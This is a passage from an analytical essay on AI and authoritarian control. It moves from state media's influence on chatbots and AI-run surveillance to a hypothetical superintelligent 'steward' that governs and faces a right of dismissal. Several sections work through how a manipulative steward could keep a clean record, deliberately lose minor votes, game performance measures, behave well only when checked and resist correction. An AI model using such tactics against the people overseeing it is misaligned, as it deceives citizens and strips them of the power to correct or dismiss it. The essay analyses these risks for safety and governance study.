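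Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, asked commercial chatbots the same questions about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese and in English, and got more favourable answers in Chinese. Propaganda in the training data could explain the difference, but so could text by ordinary Chinese writers, who may think better of their government or avoid criticising it. When the researchers trained a model further on Chinese state media, it became more favourable to the government. Such text can therefore change a model's answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap in commercial chatbots it explains.

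Many chatbots also search for documents before they answer. When Li and colleagues supplied a model with one country's state media, its answers about territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. Searching is a faster route than training, because a new article can affect an answer as soon as a search finds it.

Some propagandists seem to write mainly for AI models. The Pravda network, a group of Russian propaganda sites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood the data that models learn from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a multilingual model's developers filtered Russian-language pages to keep such material out. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predict that thousands of AI-run accounts could fake a popular consensus,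 and that later models would then learn from their posts. In the Russian experiments on Putin's ratings, people's support for him depended partly on how popular they thought he was, which suggests why a fake majority might work. But Schroeder and colleagues also note that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its posts.

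### Replacing people who might betray the ruler

Rulers who fear plots often settle for mediocre subordinates. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that autocrats can avoid this by using AI to watch subordinates more closely or to do their jobs.

China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well. The technology was primitive by today's standards, but better software would not remove the obstacle, because a government that still needs its officials cannot punish too many of them at once.

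Russia's state broadcaster RT has tried using AI to serve the regime. Its head, Margarita Simonyan, has said that some of its news anchors do not exist, and that "they won't get arrested, and the police won't search their homes". AI anchors also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign in 2022. Larger plans have been announced but not carried out. A Russian minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

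Using machines in these jobs would reduce the risk of a leak like the one that ruined Peru's Vladimiro Montesinos. It would do less to reduce a ruler's dependence on generals and police, who have most often decided whether rulers keep power. Pinochet lost power because his generals and police refused his orders, and an artificial newsreader cannot do their work. Monitoring by machine could have wider effects. In Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's model, a dictator allows some press freedom to find out which officials are failing, and a machine could provide that information instead.

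### Engineers and foreign suppliers

Gunitsky and Schneier expect the plan to make the ruler newly dependent on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems, because he cannot judge their work himself. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to install and depose emperors. The engineers choose which threats the system reports and how it presents them, so they could help a challenger by delaying an alert by a few hours.

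When computer specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government let them postpone military service, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. Gunitsky explains that a regime may need only a few engineers but cannot tell in advance which ones, so it has to keep them all.

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI systems and have to rent them from abroad. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' largest AI data centre. In June 2026 a US export order barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

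This argument is weaker for persuasion than for running a whole state. Nobody can switch off a free model that a regime has already copied onto its own computers, and in the 2025 trials a small free model became as persuasive as a leading commercial one. The argument about engineers also depends on how long AI systems will need people to maintain them. Gunitsky assumes they will need people for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects them to become fully autonomous soon. If they do, the ruler would depend on the system itself.

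### False alarms and missed threats

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe an "autocrat's calibration dilemma" in using a machine to predict who will cause trouble. The system gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to decide what score is high enough to act on. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more harmless people, whose treatment causes anger, while a high one catches fewer harmless people but misses real threats.

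Real threats are rare, which makes the choice harder. Suppose a country has ten million adults, of whom 1,000 are organising against the ruler.

| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 95%, wrongly flags 2%) | 950 | 50 | about 200,000 |
| Medium (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 800 | 200 | about 20,000 |
| High (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 500 | 500 | about 1,000 |

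Even at the high threshold, two thirds of the people flagged are harmless. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering will not remove the dilemma, partly because people adapt to surveillance by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. Local officials also manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. But a more accurate system would make fewer errors of both kinds, so the dilemma could persist in principle while harming the ruler much less.

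They expect governments to swing between tightening control and suddenly loosening it, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's abrupt retreat from its strict COVID rules in December 2022, after nationwide protests. The example fits only loosely, because people were protesting mainly against lockdowns that officials enforced on everyone, rather than false alarms from a prediction system. China's register of algorithms is more direct evidence that the settings matter to the government. Since March 2022, large platforms have had to report how their recommendation systems work and update the report when the systems change.

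The dilemma is most serious for a ruler who arrests the people his system flags, since each false alarm gives a harmless person a grievance. A spin dictator could instead offer those people jobs, show them a friendlier news feed or have a chatbot explain government policy to them. If the system flagged the wrong person, the dictator would waste a little money, but that person would have nothing to protest about.

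## Which techniques a superintelligent steward could repeat

Human rulers lost power partly because their accomplices talked, they ran short of money, they misread public opinion or they governed badly. Outside constraints, such as a vote on a fixed date or a newspaper they could not control, also limited them. A superintelligent steward might have none of the rulers' weaknesses and still face the same outside constraints.

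The table applies this distinction to the six techniques. There is evidence for the limits on human rulers, but whether the same limits would bind a steward is mostly inference, because no steward exists.

| Technique | What limited human rulers | Where the limit came from | Would it bind a steward? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or silencing the informed elite | Accomplices leaked secrets or raised their price | The ruler's weakness | Hardly, if machines replace the accomplices | Inference |
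| Capturing the media | Owners quarrelled with the ruler, and foreign platforms stayed outside his control | Both | Only if people have sources the steward does not run | Inference |
| Hiding censorship or drowning critics in noise | People noticed what they had lost and resented it | The ruler's weakness | Probably less, since it could leave everything online and steer people elsewhere | Inference; the one long trial of hidden persuasion found little effect |
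| Claiming competence and shifting blame | People checked the claims against wages and prices | The situation | Yes for harm that people feel, no for harm they cannot see | Evidence from human rulers for felt harm, inference for the rest |
| Staging votes | Rulers misread opinion, could not move the date or faced a credible alternative | Both | It would seldom misread opinion, but a fixed date and a real alternative would still matter | Inference |
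| Using courts and ordinary law | Prosecutions won rivals sympathy, and police could refuse orders | The situation | Only while humans enforce the law | Inference |

Vladimiro Montesinos's scheme in Peru collapsed after his bookkeeper stole one tape. A steward could keep the books, write the news and run the ministries itself, so it would have few people to pay and few who could leak. It might still work through many AI systems, any of which could in principle report it, but copies of one model would probably all make the same choice. If each copy is 95 percent likely to stay loyal, six copies that always decide alike have a 95 percent chance of all staying loyal, compared with 74 percent for six equally loyal accomplices who decide independently, like Montesinos's television outlets. At least one system would be more likely to report the steward if the systems came from different developers.

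A steward that most people consulted every day would be the main news medium. Viktor Orbán's party had to buy reach on Facebook and YouTube, and lost much of it when the platforms stopped selling political advertising. Whether a steward faced a similar obstacle would depend on decisions people made before it took office, above all whether they made sure that newspapers, broadcasters and other AI systems could survive without its money or computers.

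Governments that closed a popular channel or suddenly blocked a popular website annoyed people who had never cared much about politics. Most students in Beijing ignored banned news even after researchers gave them free access to it, so a steward could instead leave every critical article online and never mention it. It is uncertain how well that would work. In the longest trial so far, a chatbot that covertly tried to persuade its users for eight weeks hardly changed their opinions, although it controlled nothing else they read.

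A fall in living standards is harder to hide. Hungary's government could not argue away steep inflation, and people would notice just as quickly if a steward's mistakes raised prices or closed hospitals. They would not notice if it chose not to look for a medicine it could have found, because they would not know the medicine was possible. They might also overlook a gradual transfer of decisions from parliaments to the steward if each step made life easier.

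The rulers who lost plebiscites had expected to win them, and Fidesz misread its voters too. A steward that talked with millions of citizens every day would know their opinions far better, so it would rarely call a vote it was going to lose. Fixing the date in advance prevents the steward from choosing when to hold the vote, but also gives it years to shape public opinion.

The lack of an alternative may be the greater problem. Hungarians could replace Orbán with another politician of roughly similar ability. People who dismissed a steward would have to trust another AI or return to human institutions that governed less well. They might keep a steward they doubted because nothing else worked as well.

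After the authorities annulled the opposition's narrow win in Istanbul, voters gave it a landslide in the rerun. A steward that was good at persuasion would seldom need methods like annulment. If it did, it would depend on police and judges, who can refuse, as Augusto Pinochet's police did. Automated enforcement would remove that obstacle, so keeping human police could matter as much as a legal clause about dismissing the steward.

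### The competence model without an informed elite

Guriev and Treisman assume that an informed elite knows when a ruler is incompetent. For a steward, almost no human would belong to that elite. Let e be the probability that at least one person discovers that the steward is failing people and can prove it. With x for the share of criticism blocked, a for the share of the elite bought and L for the chance that propaganda convinces, as before, a failing steward survives with probability

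[1 − e(1 − x)(1 − a)] × L.

With e = 1, this is the original formula. The table sets L at 0.8 and assumes that the steward has bought nobody.

| Chance that someone discovers the failure (e) | Survival without censorship | Survival with complete censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 5% | 76% | 80% |

A human ruler whom every expert can see through has to censor them, bribe them or lose power. When e is 5 percent, a steward gains only four points from complete censorship, so even a manipulative one might leave the press alone. A free press would be weak evidence that the steward had nothing to hide.

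A human ruler also has to pay for manipulation with money that could have raised living standards. Guriev and Treisman find that incompetent dictators can therefore survive only if economic shocks are not too large, and that those who use censorship spend relatively more on censorship and propaganda in hard times. If managing information costs a steward almost nothing, it can pass on all the country's income to citizens, manipulate them in bad years as well as good ones, and leave no gap in the accounts for an auditor to find.

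Citizens who knew this would stop believing official good news, since it would arrive whatever the truth was, but that would not remove the steward. In the model, people keep a ruler if they think the probability that he is competent is at least θ̄ − K/β, where θ̄ is the share of possible rulers who are competent, β is the benefit of having a competent ruler, and K is the cost of removing a ruler. People who learn nothing still put that probability at θ̄, which always meets this threshold. A steward could therefore stay in power without convincing anyone, as long as nobody learned anything against it.

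K also means something different here. A legal right of dismissal lowers K by sparing people the violence of a revolt, but losing the steward's services while they look for a replacement raises it. If half of all possible stewards are good and K is half of β, the threshold is zero, and people would keep a steward even if they were certain it was bad.

Living standards would still help people recognize a bad steward if bad stewards governed visibly worse. Suppose good stewards have a bad year 10 percent of the time and bad ones 50 percent. Two bad years in a row should cut people's estimate of the chance that their steward is good from 50 percent to 4 percent, unless the steward could persuade them that any steward would have had those years. But a superintelligent AI would probably be good at producing prosperity whatever else it wanted. The dangerous difference between two stewards would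 be in their aims, which the basic model leaves out.

### Two stewards, one record

An honest steward admits its mistakes and stays in office because people have good reason to keep it. An equally able steward with an aim of its own could stay in office by shaping what people believe so that they never dismiss it. Incomes could rise under both, both could have high approval, and people might never use the correction right against either. List experiments, which detect opinions that people hide, would not distinguish them, because the manipulative steward's citizens would sincerely approve of it.

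Suppose people begin 90 percent sure that their steward is honest, and human checkers have a fixed chance each year of exposing a manipulative one. The table shows how sure they should be after 20 years without an exposure.

| Yearly chance of exposing a manipulative steward | Confidence after 20 clean years |
|---|---|
| 30% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0% | 90% |

A long clean record should reassure people only if someone had a fair chance of finding a fault.

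If the two records differed at all, the honest steward's might look slightly worse, because people would sometimes win an argument with it and overrule it. Suppose the chance that people never overrule the steward in ten years is 80 percent if it is honest and 95 percent if it is manipulative. If they start out 90 percent confident that it is honest and never overrule it in that time, their confidence should fall to 88 percent. A manipulative steward could work this out and arrange to lose now and then on matters it did not care about. Some rulers tolerate small critical newspapers for a similar reason.

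Evidence from outside the steward's control would be more useful. Researchers could pay a random group of citizens to use other sources of information, as Chen and Yang did in Beijing, and see whether their opinion of the steward fell. If it did not, the steward might be honest, or the other sources might have no better information than anyone else. The test would also fail if the steward could tell who was in the group. Engineers could look inside the system for signs of deception, but Rost notes that existing methods pick out individual features of a model and do not explain its decisions.

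### Why an aligned steward might be different

The comparison with spin dictators may be unfair to an aligned steward, meaning one whose aims matched its people's. It would have no failures or thefts to hide and could win fair elections.

But Singapore's capable leaders controlled the press anyway, and a steward could have an unselfish motive to manipulate. If it foresaw voters making a terrible mistake, a small deception might seem the kindest way to stop them. Good aims and great ability do not prevent manipulation, so a steward's designers would have to prevent it separately.

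Soares and colleagues forbid manipulation in their definition of corrigibility, but only manipulation of the programmers. For a steward, the ban would have to cover everyone who votes on its future. The researchers would rather remove the incentive to manipulate than restrain a system that still has it, because an AI smarter than its makers might get around any restraint.

Designers could make a steward value dismissal exactly as much as staying in office. A steward that values dismissal less has a reason to prevent it, while one that values it more has a reason to provoke it, perhaps by doing harm until people dismiss it. An exact balance removes both incentives in the simplest example that Soares and colleagues analyse, but in 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements for safe shutdown.

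Developers have since published rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let anyone use its models for manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic life. The models may not adopt self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating resources as goals of their own. They also should not avoid topics in ways that, "if repeated at scale, may shut out some viewpoints from public life". A steward that followed these rules could hardly use the techniques that work by controlling information.

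If people have only a right to dismiss a steward and nobody uses it, the steward stays in power. A rule OpenAI has for models working on their own could help. Each assignment must include a timer, and when the time runs out, the model stops until someone confirms a new assignment. Under a similar rule, a steward would lose its power unless people renewed it. But OpenAI also warns that people who have to confirm too many trivial steps may get used to confirming everything. If people renewed a steward's mandate out of habit, the vote would be little more than a plebiscite.

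These rules do not describe a steward, however. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Where instructions conflict, the rules rank OpenAI's above those of the businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' above the user's. If such a system governed, much would depend on whose instructions ranked first.

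OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the rules. Training can lag behind changes to the rules, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. *SpecEval* (2025) used AI judges to audit how well 16 models followed such rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on average but lower on some key rules, including the one about avoiding political manipulation. That model is now old, and OpenAI reports broad improvement since. But a far more capable system might score well only because it had learned when people were checking.

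### Voters with AI advisers

AI could also make voters harder to mislead. The political economist Andrew Hall argues in *Building Political Superintelligence* that AI can make intelligence easy to obtain, as the printing press did for information. He cites Snyder and Stromberg's study of American newspapers, which found that where the press covered politics more, voters knew more about their candidates and were less partisan, and legislators worked harder. Hall imagines giving every citizen an automated delegate that would follow council meetings, track representatives between elections and suggest how to vote.

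In the reworked model, such delegates would raise e. If they increased the chance of discovering a failing steward from 5 to 50 percent, the steward's chance of surviving without censorship would fall from 76 to 40 percent. Millions of people would in effect join the informed elite, making it far harder to buy off.

Current systems are not ready for this. Hall reports that AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty of material on the party's website but very little from established newspapers. When he tested AI recommendations for shareholder votes, small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse them. Agents he gave repetitive work began to express different political views. He thinks researchers can solve all of these problems.

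Ownership may be harder to solve. Hall asks whether an agent would file a complaint against the company whose model it runs on. He also thinks the rules AI companies publish for their models do not bind those companies, because each one writes, interprets and enforces its own rules and can change them at any time. If citizens' delegates ran on the steward itself, people would be asking it to report on its own government. Delegates would raise e only if they were independent of the steward and capable enough to understand what it was doing.

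### Power that nobody uses

Even a steward that never misled anyone might leave people unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and says one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. A horse whose rider lets it wander is not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. Rost applies this standard to a steward and concludes that its power to interfere would come from the gap in ability between it and people, so reforming its office would not remove that power.

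Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would count against God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overthrow him, yet many people hope that he exists. Luck imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that plans to attack other civilisations. He argues that an AI that stepped in would be better than one that could never act against human interests. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons, a power he compares to that of parents over children.

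These examples give limited support to a steward that influences votes about itself. Preventing an attack on others is very different from influencing a vote on whether to keep you in office. Parents' power ends when their children grow up, and courts can remove children from bad parents. Luck accepts that adults are not like children, and he is not particularly confident that an AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. People would have trouble finding out whether it was, since good and bad stewards can leave the same record.

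Pettit's standard would be of little use if it condemned everyone who knows more than the people they advise. Luck cites Arnold and Harris, who define power as arbitrary to the extent that the people under it have no effective rules or procedures for controlling its use. An ordinary doctor's power is not arbitrary by that definition, because a patient can ignore the advice, ask another doctor or complain to a regulator.

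A superintelligent adviser with no legal powers is a harder case. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, and such an adviser could manipulate people without their noticing. On a strict reading of his view, that ability alone would mean it dominates them, even if it had always been honest. That reading seems too harsh, because it would make the best available expert's ability a reason not to consult them.

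Pettit also holds that domination comes in degrees, which suggests a more useful test. The harder an adviser is to check, ignore or replace, the more dangerous it is. One superintelligent adviser among several independent ones might do fairly well. A steward that governed, informed the public and advised people on whether to renew its mandate would do very badly, however good its intentions. Dividing those jobs among separate systems would at least partly answer Pettit.

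### Guardians who know enough

The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised guardianship, the idea that those who know best should rule. As Rost summarises him, guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any group of people has ever shown. A superintelligent AI might have the knowledge. Dahl's case against guardianship would then rest on virtue, which people cannot observe directly, and on reasons for self-government that do not depend on the guardian's ability.

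Rost cites several such reasons. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing more than others does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them, and calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. Communities may also value governing themselves even when someone else would do it better. Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups reason better together than individual experts do, but her evidence concerns humans and may not hold for an AI. A defender of the steward could answer Estlund that it governs because people voted for it. That reply works only while voters can actually use their right of correction to take the authority back.

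People can also give their power away bit by bit, without being manipulated. Rost describes legislatures that see a steward succeed in one field and then hand it another, each time by a proper vote. In an emergency, it might act beyond its mandate and receive approval afterwards. The vague boundaries between fields also give it room to expand.

Ancient Rome appointed dictators for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Rost points out that Cincinnatus was only somewhat more capable than the people around him, who could hold him to his promise. A superintelligent steward would be far more capable than its people, and they might be unable to hold it to its promise.

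### Judging a superior mind

Rost's central claim is that people can oversee those who govern them only if both sides understand roughly as much. But legislators can supervise a central bank without matching its expertise. With help from their own economists, they can tell whether it met its inflation target, question its officials and replace them.

With a central bank, one of these checks can fail while the others hold. Suppose each of three checks has a 60 percent chance of catching a serious failure. If they work independently, all three miss it about 6 percent of the time. If they all depend on the same ability to understand the steward, and so succeed or fail together, they miss it 40 percent of the time.

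Judging a steward by its results would also be less reliable, because the steward could predict how people would measure its performance and influence those measures. Rost adds that the steward might be the only one able to tell whether a measure still captured what people cared about.

He considers the objection that this reasoning is circular, since a ruler whose thinking no citizen can follow seems certain to fail standards drawn from democratic theory. He replies that the standards give mixed results when he applies them to sentencing software, central banks and emergency powers. This shows that the standards can distinguish among existing institutions, but not that a superhuman one could ever pass.

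Some kinds of oversight also don't require parity. Someone who cannot solve a hard puzzle can often check the answer, and Hungarians could blame their government for rising prices without understanding monetary policy. Rost partly agrees, and suggests restricting a steward to fields where people can judge the outcome and having several AI systems check one another. These safeguards still leave the problem of harm that appears late or that only the steward could measure.

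People may also become worse at oversight the longer they rely on AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how long use of automation wears down the skills that supervisors need. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a system does, the less ready its operator is to take over when it fails. People who keep approving an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. In one study the 2026 paper cites, users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. Much of the evidence comes from programming and other everyday uses of AI, and some of it is preliminary. But it suggests that a right to correct the steward could become useless without any manipulation, because people would no longer know when to use it. They might slow the decline by regularly governing some fields without the steward.

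Rival AI systems might partly make up for what people cannot understand. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that democracy would survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI". One reader replies that an ASI could steer public opinion so easily that democracy would hardly matter. Others answer that there may be many ASIs, which could police one another for manipulation. None of them offers evidence, and much would depend on how far ahead the most capable system was.

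According to the essay, relying on the AI itself to protect democracy also creates a dilemma. The AI would have to refuse any order to take away people's liberties, so people could not correct it on that point. If its designers had wrongly defined what it should protect, nobody could fix the mistake. A steward that accepted every correction would avoid this danger, but anyone who gained control of the right to correct it could use the steward to abolish everyone else's rights.
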